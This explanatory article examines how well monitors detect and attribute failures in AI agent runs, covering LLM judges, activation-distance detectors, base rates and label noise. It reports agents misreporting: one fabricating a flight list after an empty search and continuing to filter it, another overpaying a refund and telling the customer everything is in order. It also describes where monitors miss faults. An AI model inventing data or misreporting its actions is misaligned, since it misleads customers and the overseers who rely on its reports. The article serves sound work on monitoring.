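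A later experiment supports that reading. In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) asked models for the afternoon departures from flight lists of different lengths, built by adding rows to the same data. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly 83% of the time with five rows but only 6% of the time with 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right 67% of the time at 100 rows. Neither is a leading model now, and current ones may handle much longer tables.

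In 96 of 99 failures that Hoang audited, the rows were real but the selection was wrong. In one conversation, the model listed 55 of 74 flights. The user then asked for only the afternoon flights. There were 11, but the model worked from its own incomplete list and returned 45.

A receipt would reveal the mistake in the 55-row table, because the recorded count is 74. It would be less useful for the next answer, because all 45 flights are in the record and the receipt for the original search doesn't include a count of afternoon flights. The harness would have to apply the afternoon filter itself to find the error, and it would then have the correct table and no need for the model's version.

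### Sending the data around the model

Hoang recommends this alternative, in which the harness stores the search results and sends the rows directly to the customer's screen. If the customer asks for afternoon flights, the model only translates the request into a filter, such as "departure after 12:00", and ordinary code applies it to the stored rows.

Hoang ran both designs through 24 scripted conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, three times each. When the data bypassed the model, 92.3% of turns were fully correct, compared with 45.7% when the model rewrote the tables. With partial credit for matching fields, the scores were 98.2% and 82.7%. The bypass was also faster, averaging 4.9 seconds per turn instead of 31.7. Hoang tested both designs only on flight data. He works for AwardWise, the company that runs the agent.

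The earlier study reports 100% accuracy for the bypass "by construction". This figure comes more from the design than from a test, since the rows match the tool's output because nothing rewrites them. The agent can still ask for the wrong rows, and a wrong filter caused 22 of the 26 failed turns in the bypass version.

The bypass did make missing data easier to see. In one early run, the flight search delivered nothing, but the model that wrote its own tables made up a plausible list of flights and kept filtering them for five more turns. With the bypass, the same failure gave the customer an empty table. The company's prompt had encouraged the model to invent data, and correcting the prompt stopped most such inventions.

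The bypass removes a source of error but raises no flags, so a wrong price from the tool goes straight to the customer. Any text the model writes beside the table still needs checking. The shop could nevertheless use the same design for refunds, with the harness printing the order number and amount from the payment system's reply. After an overpayment, the message would at least show the $94 the customer received. If the agent had never called the refund tool, there would be no amount to print.

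## How well can a monitor that reads the whole run find the fault?

A monitor that reads the whole run can compare the agent's thoughts, calls, tool results and answer with one another. In tests published in 2026, such monitors caught many failed runs but also flagged many sound ones, and they were much worse at identifying the faulty step. Some of their scores were no better than those of simple rules that don't use the run's contents.

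Suppose the lookup returns $84 for the kettle, the agent refunds $94 at its third step, and it then tells the customer that everything is in order. Detection means deciding that something in this run went wrong, while attribution means naming the step responsible, here the refund call. A shop needs only detection to hold back a message, but a developer who wants to fix the agent needs to know which step failed.

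Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, made fault attribution a research task. The monitor has to name the agent at fault and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The monitor is told that the run failed, information a live monitor doesn't have.

### Judges find the run more often than the step

AgentHallu, from Liu and colleagues, contains 693 runs, of which 443 are hallucinated and 250 are sound. Thirteen language models received each request with the complete run, classified the run as hallucinated or sound and, if it was hallucinated, identified the earliest responsible step.

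GPT-5 was the best at detection, with a macro-F1 of 70.2%, compared with 48.5% for random guessing. It classified 70.6% of the runs correctly, although a judge that called every run hallucinated would have classified 63.9% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at attribution and named the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs. Eight open models averaged 10.9%, barely above the random baseline of 8.7%. If a judge misses a hallucinated run, it is also scored as failing to name the step, so missed detections lower the attribution score too.

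Attribution depended heavily on the kind of error. The table gives the share of steps that the five commercial models named correctly:

| Kind of error | Average | Best model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 54.9% | 64.4% | 10.3% |
| False information from the user | 47.9% | 61.6% | 7.4% |
| Retrieval | 34.6% | 45.1% | 8.8% |
| Planning | 26.9% | 31.3% | 9.6% |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 19.4% | 7.2% |

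Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model on tool-use errors. GPT-5 identified only 4.9% of the steps with these errors, fewer than random guessing would. Human annotators initially agreed on 85.4% of the steps in the tool-use tasks, more than in any other subject, so unclear labels don't seem to explain the low scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble tracking how each call changes the state of the environment. Most judges did poorly on missing calls, unnecessary calls and wrong arguments. Claude did noticeably better on simultaneous calls that conflicted with each other, which leave a more visible contradiction in the record.

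These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs. Before the human annotation, Liu and colleagues had four models judge every run and removed the runs on which all four agreed. This removed the easy cases and any where all four made the same mistake. The four models were among the 13 tested, so the filter may have affected their scores more than the others'.

### Judging one step at a time

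Liu and colleagues also gave three of the judges the run one step at a time. After each step, the judge decided whether the run so far contained a hallucination, and it stopped at the first one it found. This setup is closer to live monitoring because the judge has no access to later steps.

| Judge | Right step, whole run | Right step, one at a time | Input tokens, whole run | Input tokens, one at a time |
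|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 42.7% | 7,426 | 25,454 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19.0% | 35.9% | 6,494 | 11,457 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 31.2% | 5,017 | 15,630 |

Judging step by step helped all three models find where a fault began, and GPT-5's attribution score overtook Gemini's 41.1%. Their ability to detect whether there was a fault hardly changed, with GPT-5's macro-F1 falling from 70.2% to 68.5%.

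The extra cost comes from reading the early steps again and again. If a run has $n$ steps of equal length and the judge never stops early, it reads

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

times as much text as it would in a single pass. That is 4.5 times as much for eight steps and 15.5 times for 30. Storing the text that the judge has already processed can reduce the cost, but a long run still requires a judgment after every step.

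Attribution was also less accurate on longer runs. GPT-5 named the right step in 40.3% of runs with at most five steps and 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to distracting material in the longer record. But longer runs also have more steps to choose from, so a random guess would be right 20% to 33% of the time in a run of three to five steps and at most 9% in a run of 11 or more. GPT-5's lead over a random guess is at least as large on the long runs, so the decline is weak evidence that it reads them less well, although it does mean that developers are given the wrong step more often.

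### Do newer models do better?

All of the AgentHallu judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have higher attribution scores on other tests. Qiu and colleagues planted errors in agent runs and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. In English, detection accuracy was about 72% for all three models, and attribution accuracy (naming the turn where the error began) was between 73% and 76%. In Chinese, detection accuracy was 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 51% for the other two, and attribution accuracy was between 54% and 57%.

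Detection accuracy in English is close to GPT-5's 70.6% on AgentHallu, and attribution accuracy is far higher. It isn't clear how much of this is progress, because the runs and the errors are different. Planted errors may be easier to locate than those left after Liu and colleagues' filter.

In another test with injected errors, a newer model had no advantage. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked three judges to find the one injected error in each of 311 runs of a text-game agent. The runs had 30 steps, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors, Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2% and o3 found 56.3%. The models in these two studies are no longer among the strongest, but it would be unwise to assume that a newer judge has solved the problem.

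### A judge that flagged half of the sound runs

Badave and colleagues ran six model configurations on 42 industrial maintenance tasks. Human reviewers found a hallucination in 153 of the 224 runs with a complete label. The LLM judge had a precision of 79.7% and a recall of 92.2%, for an F1 of 0.855.

That F1 looks good until one compares it with a detector that flags every run. Since 68.3% of the runs were hallucinated, flagging everything would give a precision of 0.683 and a recall of 1, so

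$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.683 \times 1}{0.683 + 1} \approx 0.812$$

The judge leads the detector that flags everything by only 0.043, and it flagged 36 of the 71 sound runs (51%). The gap is wider on macro-F1, where the judge scores 0.72 and the detector scores 0.41. The judge is therefore getting useful information from the runs, and its score is close to GPT-5's 0.70 on AgentHallu.

The judge was also much better at some types of error than others. The table shows how many of the human-labelled errors it found, and where in a step the reviewers located them:

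| Type | Found by judge | F1 | Thought | Action | Tool result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 78 of 95 | 0.784 | 22% | 48% | 4% | 27% |
| Factual | 50 of 65 | 0.719 | 23% | 31% | 5% | 40% |
| Scope | 32 of 48 | 0.719 | 29% | 35% | 3% | 33% |
| Logical | 4 of 21 | 0.258 | 26% | 44% | 19% | 11% |
| Referential | 3 of 17 | 0.222 | 44% | 40% | 0% | 16% |

Procedural errors, such as skipping a required step, appeared most often in the agent's actions, while factual errors appeared most often in its responses. Referential errors, in which the agent refers to something absent from the earlier steps, appeared most often in its thoughts. A check on tool calls would therefore catch different failures from a check on answers.

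The low scores for logical and referential errors are based on only 38 cases. Badave and colleagues note that two qualified reviewers could disagree about whether a claim is an invention or a bad inference. The judge and the reviewer agreed that 141 runs contained hallucinations, but they chose exactly the same set of hallucination types in only 82 of them.

Hallucinations peaked at 63 cases in the third subtask of a run and fell to nine by the eighth. Badave and colleagues think the risk first grows as context accumulates and then shrinks as the remaining work narrows. A simpler explanation for the decline is that fewer runs have an eighth subtask, and the counts aren't adjusted for this.

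### The expected answer and the "clarity" flag

The judge's prompt also included the expected answer to each task, which a live monitor wouldn't have. The judge could therefore flag a run because the result was wrong, without finding any unsupported step. Badave and colleagues report no results for the judge without the expected answer, so the F1 of 0.855 is weak evidence of how it would do on live runs.

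The human labels may not be fully independent of the judge either. The paper describes the reviewers as blind to the judge's verdicts, but the file for each run included the verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. Reviewers who saw the verdict before labeling might have leaned toward agreeing with it, which would raise the judge's score.

Badave and colleagues propose a much simpler signal for live monitoring. Their test framework, AssetOpsBench, gives every run a yes-or-no flag for "clarity and justification". Reviewers had found hallucinations in 94.3% of the runs that failed this check and 9.1% of those that passed. The flag's AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.689 for the best of three trained classifiers.

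For a yes-or-no signal, if ties count as half, AUROC is the average of recall and the share of sound runs that it passes:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false positive rate})}{2}$$

The LLM judge's recall of 0.922 and false positive rate of 0.507 correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71, slightly above that of the best trained classifier. The clarity flag seems far better than both.

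However, the framework sets this flag at the end of the run, and the flag evaluates whether the agent's reasoning was clear and justified, which is very close to evaluating whether the agent hallucinated. The result shows that two evaluations of the same finished run tend to agree. It doesn't provide an early warning, although the paper's abstract describes the signals as available "during the agent loop". To use the flag on live traffic, a company would first need a reliable way to evaluate the agent's reasoning during the run, which is most of the problem of detecting hallucinations.

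Of the three trained classifiers, one read single steps, another compared each step with the earlier ones, and the last read the complete run. Their F1 scores were between 0.533 and 0.590, below the 0.812 from flagging everything. They had only 225 runs to learn from, so these results are a poor test of what trained monitors can do.

### Measuring how unusual a run is

A monitor can also look for runs that differ from successful ones, without judging whether each claim is right. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) did this using the agent's activations. Their method needs no labelled failures, only some runs that the operator knows succeeded, such as refunds the shop has confirmed were correct.

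Just before the agent acts at step $t$, the monitor records the activations $h_t$ from the model's final layer. This is a list of $d$ numbers. It then calculates

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each number across the steps of the successful runs. The formula expresses each difference from the mean in standard deviations, squares these values, averages them and takes the square root. If there were only two numbers, one and three standard deviations from their means, the distance would be $\sqrt{(1^2 + 3^2)/2} \approx 2.24$. The model in the main test has 4,096.

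A run's score is its largest $z_t$, so one very unusual step is enough to raise a flag. The operator sets the threshold from the successful runs, for example so that the monitor flags 10% of them.

Naagarajan and Streif tested the method on 660 simulated airline and retail conversations from tau-bench, with Llama 3.1 8B as the agent. This small model failed 596 of them, usually by stopping early or handing the customer to a human colleague. They compared the distance with several other signals:

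| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance in activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated calls or text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance in the meaning of the text | 0.551 |
| LLM judge | 0.433 |

The distance did best, but counting the steps came fairly close. Removing the effect of transcript length lowered the distance's AUROC to 0.679. Its AUROC was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720) on a separate set of 73 failures and 62 successes in which no tool had returned an error. This is probably the most relevant figure for failures with no visible warning, and it is only modestly better than guessing.

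The judge was Mistral-Small-24B, an open model that is weak by current standards, used with one fixed prompt. It labeled 99% of the runs as failures, so the 0.433 comes from ranking the runs by the probability it assigned to that verdict. A correct run in tau-bench can end with the same polite handoff as a failed one, so the transcript may not show whether the run failed. Advani's stronger judges had similar trouble on tau2-bench.

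The method scores a run in about a millisecond or less, and in one test five successful runs were enough for a usable reference. Mixing up to 30% failed runs into the reference did almost no harm, which matters because a company won't always know which of its runs succeeded. But like the activation-based checks on single tool calls, the method requires access to the model's internals. Naagarajan and Streif also advise recalibrating it for each use and after changes to the agent.

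The monitor may also be worse at detecting wrong answers than at detecting an agent giving up. On school math problems with a calculator, where a failure was a confident wrong answer, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across four models. The refund agent that pays $94 and closes the conversation with no sign of trouble probably resembles these failures more than the ones in the main test.

In simulated tests, the score of a monitor that compares text may depend on who writes the customer's messages. In an earlier set of 165 conversations, GPT-4o played the customer and the text-based distance had an AUROC of 0.805. When an open model played the customer instead, with the agent's settings unchanged, that AUROC fell to 0.547, while the activation-based distance stayed at about 0.8. Real customers could change the text monitor's score again.

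### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif then compared attribution methods with rules that name the first, middle or last step of every run. The table shows the best such rule for each set of failed runs, and the accuracy of a method that does read the run:

| Failed runs | Best rule | Rule's accuracy | Method that reads the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench retail, Llama 8B | Last | 96% | 12% |
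| tau-bench airline, Llama 8B | Last | 88% | 53% |
| tau-bench airline, Llama 70B | Last | 67% | 31% |
| tau-bench airline, Gemma 27B | Last | 41% | 44% |
| tau-bench airline, Qwen 7B | Last | 15% | 32% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | First | 16% | 30% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Last | 12% | 17% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Middle | 5% | 3% |

On the three sets of Llama runs, always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time and easily beat every method that read the run. This has more to do with how the researchers labelled the runs than with how agents fail. They replayed each run and labelled as decisive the first action after which the correct outcome was no longer reachable. A refund to the wrong customer could be such an action. But if the agent stops before issuing a refund, the shop can still issue it, so no step made the failure unavoidable.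 In those cases they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end of the run.

Most of the failures were of this kind. In the larger set of 596 failures, replay found a decisive step in only 66, or 11.1%. When the researchers scored the position rules on 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. So the advantage of naming the last step almost disappeared when the label reflected an actual turning point. (Random guessing does well there because many of the runs are short.)

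The correction they propose is simple. If $f$ is an attribution method, its positional lift is

$$L(f) = \text{accuracy}(f) - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}$$

To avoid favoring the rule, they choose it on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, then average over many splits. A positive lift larger than chance would explain means the method probably used something in the run besides position. For the airline runs by Llama 8B, the lift is 0.53 − 0.88 = −0.35.

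A negative lift doesn't prove that a method got no information from the run. On the same airline runs, an open judge named the labelled step 41% of the time with the original prompt, and 85% of the time when the researchers explained that the label for an unfinished task was the point where the agent gave up. On the runs by Llama 70B, the same change raised the judge's accuracy from 5% to 31%. Much of the apparent failure was therefore a disagreement about which step counts as "decisive". Without the explanation, the judge tended to choose an early cause, which may be more useful to a developer than the moment the agent stopped.

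No method that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves on agent runs had a lift that remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Two judges did clearly beat the position rules at finding the first wrong step in math solutions, so the correction doesn't rule out every method.

Some published systems also beat the rules on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right on 15.9% of the algorithm-generated runs, while the RAFFLES system was reportedly right on 51.6%. *AgenTracer* presents an 8-billion-parameter model trained to trace failures. On the same runs, it was right 42.9% of the time when it had the correct answer to the task and 37.3% when it didn't. On the hand-crafted runs it scored 20.7%, which is not reliably better than the 12.1% from always naming the last step.

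By Naagarajan and Streif's count, the best results in the original Who&When study were 25.4% and 8.6%. The 25.4% is higher than the score from always naming the first step, but not by a statistically clear margin, and always naming the second step scores 26.0%. The 8.6% is lower than the score from always naming the last step. Liu and colleagues compared their AgentHallu judges only with random guessing, so their results don't show how much of the 41.1% a rule based only on step position would match.

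### Is there always one faulty step?

The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks in tau2-bench and 63.3% on retail tasks, but only 7.6% for a coding agent. The coding agent's share depended heavily on the definition. The researchers inserted the known repair after each step and checked whether the software's tests passed. When they checked only whether the repair could still be inserted, the share rose to 52.4%.

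People can still agree on a critical step in some kinds of run. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled 400 failed tau2-bench runs and 86 coding runs. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on the tau2-bench runs and 0.67 on the coding runs, which averaged about 120 steps, four times as many as the others.

Naagarajan and Streif examined 143 runs from TRAIL, a collection of real agent runs with errors marked by people. They found more than one marked error in 81% of the runs, with an average of four. GPT-4o never named the labelled step exactly, but it came within two steps in 18% of the runs. A short list of suspect steps may be more useful to a developer than a single choice, especially when fixing one error would leave the others in place.

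### Clues left by injected errors

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by creating the fault themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the responsible step is known.

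However, injection can leave other clues. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately, with no access to the task. It found the error in all 311 text-game runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another agent system. It couldn't compare a claim with an earlier tool result, so it must have relied on how the faulty steps were written.

The text-game runs had an even simpler clue. In all but one of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error, because the resumed steps contained no reasoning. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore located the error 99.7% of the time.

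Judges trained on these runs learned to depend on that clue. Two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, scored at least 99.7% after training, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error itself. The smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one lost 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points.

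This makes high scores on the benchmark hard to interpret. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". A system could score that high on some of these runs without being able to check one step against another.

Results on natural failures are more informative. Xu and Gao also used AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected errors with mistakes agents made on their own. After every turn, the monitor must judge whether a failure has occurred, and it gets credit only if its first alarm identifies the right turn.

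| Monitor | 108 injected errors | 55 natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The classifier trained on activations ranked first overall, but it did much worse than either language model on natural failures. Injected errors made up 66% of the test, and the classifier would have fallen behind DeepSeek if they had made up less than 63%. The type of task may explain part of its weakness on natural failures, since all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from other agent tasks. On those other tasks alone, the classifier's gap between injected and natural failures shrank from 46.9 points to 8.5, which is within the noise.

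A company choosing a monitor should therefore test it on natural failures from its own agent. The test should also include successful runs, because these attribution scores cover only failed ones. A monitor that identifies the faulty turn in 60% of failed runs could still interrupt a large share of successful runs. *CatchBench* (2026) notes the same limitation in Who&When Pro, which doesn't test live prediction under a limit on false alarms.

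## How often is a flag wrong in live traffic?

When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms, even from a detector that did well in tests. The share of flags that are correct depends on the detector's recall, its false positive rate and the base rate of failures in the traffic. Published tests usually give the first two. A company has to measure the base rate in its own traffic, and it should check whether the other two figures hold for its agent.

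### One detector at three base rates

Call the base rate $b$, the recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$. Of all runs, a share $rb$ are bad and flagged, and a share $f(1-b)$ are sound and flagged. The share of flags that are right is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

As an example, take the LLM judge that had the results of extra queries in Dip and colleagues' counting test. It flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of the clean ones. In 1,000 runs, those rates would give:

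| Bad runs | Bad runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one in five) | 165 | 111 | 60% |
| 50 (one in twenty) | 41 | 132 | 24% |
| 10 (one in a hundred) | 8 | 138 | 6% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer bad runs to find and slightly more sound runs that it can wrongly flag.

At a base rate of 1%, better recall hardly improves precision. A judge that caught every bad run but still flagged 13.9% of the sound ones would have a precision of only 7%. For half of the flags to be right at the original recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

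Overlooking this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy. A high AUROC gives no protection against it, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes.

Test sets often contain far more failures than live traffic would. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's sets, 144 of 165 runs had failed. They combined their activation-based distance with signals from the text and from tool errors, and set the detector to flag 10% of successful runs. Its precision on that set was 97.8%, but they calculate that it would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did. A stricter threshold, which flags 5% of successful runs, would raise those last two figures to 38% and 10% but lower recall from 63.2% to 57.6%.

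Base rates also differ widely between test sets. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models hallucinated on 2.5% of the questions in one set and 93% in another. A detector with the error rates in the table above would have a precision of 13% on the easy set and 99% on the hard one.

Tools that look for fake citations have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models recognize made-up or altered references, and calculated their precision (the share of flags that are right) for a conference where 2% of references are fake. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the highest precision of the independent tools, about 16%, but it missed more than half of the fakes. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the fakes and would have a precision of about 11%. GPT-5.1 caught 84% but also flagged 41% of the real references, so only about 4% of its flags would be right.

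### False alarms add up over a run

A monitor that judges every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent. The share of sound 20-step runs with at least one flag is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.33$$

which is the same arithmetic as for a groundedness check on an answer with 20 claims. With 50 steps, the share is 64%. Even if the monitor caught every bad run, only 14% of the 20-step runs it flagged would be bad at a base rate of 5%. To flag no more than 2% of sound 20-step runs, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% per step.

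In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A monitor that misreads the customer's first message, for example, may flag every later step that depends on it. In 100 sound runs of 20 steps, a 2% rate produces 40 false flags on average, however they are distributed:

- Independent errors spread them over about 33 runs.
- If each affected run gets four flags, they fall on 10 runs.
- If every step of an affected run gets a flag, they fall on two runs.
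- If no run gets more than one flag, they fall on 40 runs.

When the monitor's errors cluster in the same runs, it flags fewer sound runs than a calculation assuming independent errors would suggest. But from the per-step error rate alone, we can tell only that the monitor will flag between 2% and 40% of sound runs.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, avoid having to estimate how the errors depend on one another. They take runs known to have succeeded, record the highest suspicion score each one reached at any step, and set the threshold from those maxima. If the operator wants to flag at most a share $\alpha$ of sound runs, and accepts a chance $\delta$ that an unlucky sample makes the real share higher, the number of successful runs needed is at least

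$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The minimum sample is 59 runs when $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, and 299 when $\alpha$ is 1% and $\delta$ stays at 5%. With a sample that small, the threshold has to be the highest score in it, so the detector may miss many bad runs. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. The guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the ones in the sample.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues aimed to flag at most 40% of successful runs. Using the judge's probabilities directly flagged 60% of them. Setting the threshold from the maximum scores reduced this to 12%, but the share of failed runs flagged also fell, from 84% to 36%. Their full method, which also learns from labelled runs how scores develop in successes and failures, flagged 31% of successful runs and 78% of failed ones.

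### Labels limit what a test can measure

Researchers calculate recall and false positive rates from labels that contain mistakes, and these mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, and a reviewer finds them all but also marks 2% of the sound runs as bad. About 30 runs are then labeled bad. A perfect detector would flag only the 10 real ones, so its recall would appear to be 33%. If 500 of the runs were bad, the same 2% error rate would lower its apparent recall only to 98%.

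People can agree fairly well on hallucination labels when the task is simple. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) collected 900 short answers to factual questions. Two people independently labelled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81. Seven LLM judges agreed with the main human labeller much less consistently, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.78 depending on the judge, its prompt and the model that had written the answers.

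GPT-5.4 had both the lowest and the highest score. Human annotators labeled an answer as hallucinated if it contained something false. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 sound answers from Mistral 7B when prompted to check whether the reference answer supported everything in the response, and 40 when prompted to check for factual errors instead. Claude Opus 4.7's results were similar with both prompts. A detector can therefore look much worse than it is if it checks for unsupported claims but the labels record false ones.

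Agreement on agent runs can be even lower. In Badave and colleagues' data, a detector that matched the human reviewer perfectly would score badly against the LLM judge's labels.

Label errors can also change which detector looks best. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine detectors. They looked for errors only where a language model had disagreed with the label, which may have favored the general language models over MiniCheck. Still, small differences between detectors are weak evidence unless someone has checked the labels.

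### What happened when researchers repeated the tests

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several detectors against two kinds of label. The first, often used in earlier studies, counts an answer as hallucinated if it has a low ROUGE score, meaning it shares few words with a reference answer. The second comes from an LLM judge, whose labels agreed much better with people's.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Kim and colleagues repeated their citation test with newer papers and reran the original test four months later.

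| What changed | Detector | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels: ROUGE to LLM judge | Perplexity | AUROC | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Labels: ROUGE to LLM judge | Semantic entropy | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Data: RAGTruth to SQuAD | Linear classifier on activations | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Data: RAGTruth to SQuAD | ReDeEP, which reads attention and activations | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Papers: 2021–2023 to 2024–2025 | GPT-5.1 | False positive rate | 41.1% | 75.9% |
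| Date: May to September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | False positive rate | 7.2% | 15.4% |

The perplexity result, which comes from answers by Mistral 7B, is the worst case in its study. Scores for answers by a Llama model changed much less, and semantic entropy's average for Llama rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760. Part of the problem is that ROUGE tends to give long answers a low score even when they are correct, so a detector could score better by flagging long answers. Simple rules based only on answer length did about as well as some of the complex detectors.

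RAGTruth had a similar shortcut. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the answers that turned structured data into text, but in only 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every structured-data answer regardless of its content. Its AUROC was 0.71, almost as high as ReDeEP's 0.73. A detector can score well on RAGTruth by recognizing the type of task, but that doesn't help a shop whose agent only handles refunds.

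The change in Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate is more worrying for an operator, because the model's name and the test entries hadn't changed. At a low base rate, doubling the false positive rate roughly halves precision if recall doesn't change. Kim and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly affected the ranking of the models. A published comparison may help a company choose a judge, but the company shouldn't expect the same rates from its own prompt.

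Some detectors do work on models they weren't trained on. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that detectors trained on one model's answers worked well on answers from others. The detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) was trained only on answers from GPT-4o mini. It also worked on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, though less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

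Detectors seem to be less accurate on new subjects. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that detectors trained on general questions sometimes did worse than chance in another field, and concludes that each field needs its own labels. Advani's word-frequency detector had the same weakness on agent runs.

Simulated agent runs add further uncertainty because a detector's score can depend on the style of the injected errors or on which model plays the customer. The 82.4% and 13.9% in the base-rate example also come from injected errors, so either figure could be quite different in a real shop.

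### Measuring a detector in use

An operator can choose a starting threshold from runs it knows were good, as described above. After that, reviewing a random sample of flagged runs gives the detector's precision. Recall is harder to measure because the missed failures are among runs that nobody has examined. If there are $F$ flagged runs with precision $p$, and $U$ unflagged runs of which a share $m$ are bad, then

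$$\text{recall} = \frac{pF}{pF + mU}$$

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 requests a month and 1% of the runs are bad. With the judge's rates from the base-rate example, the detector flags 14,585 runs, of which 824 are bad. Of the 85,415 runs it doesn't flag, 176 are bad, or about one in 485.

To have a 95% chance of finding even one of these, reviewers would need to read

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

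unflagged runs, which is about 1,450. A sample of 300 would more likely than not contain no failures. Finding none in 300 would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the unflagged runs are bad. This would still allow for about 850 missed failures and a recall of 49%. Estimating the number of missed failures to within half of its true value, in either direction, would take roughly 7,000 reviews.

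Reviewers can often learn more from the same number of runs by picking suspicious ones more often and correcting for it afterward. If $z_i$ is 1 when reviewed run $i$ is bad and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the chance of picking that run on each draw, the estimate is

$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{z_i}{U q_i}$$

If a bad run was ten times as likely to be picked as it would have been in a plain random sample, it counts as a tenth of a failure.

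*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this correction with a method that divides cases into groups and samples each group in proportion to its size. With 100 labels on an image classifier with a 1% error rate, the mean squared error of the estimate from random sampling was about nine times as large as with the combined method. On a credit data set, it was only 1.4 times as large.

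Those were ordinary classifiers, and the gain for an agent monitor would depend on how high it scores the failures it misses. If a wrong refund gets the same score as a correct one, picking high-scoring runs won't help find it. Every run should have some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out a class of failures.

If reviewers wrongly marked 0.5% of sound runs as bad, the estimated number of missed failures would more than triple. A second person should therefore confirm each failure the reviewers find, which takes little time because there are so few.

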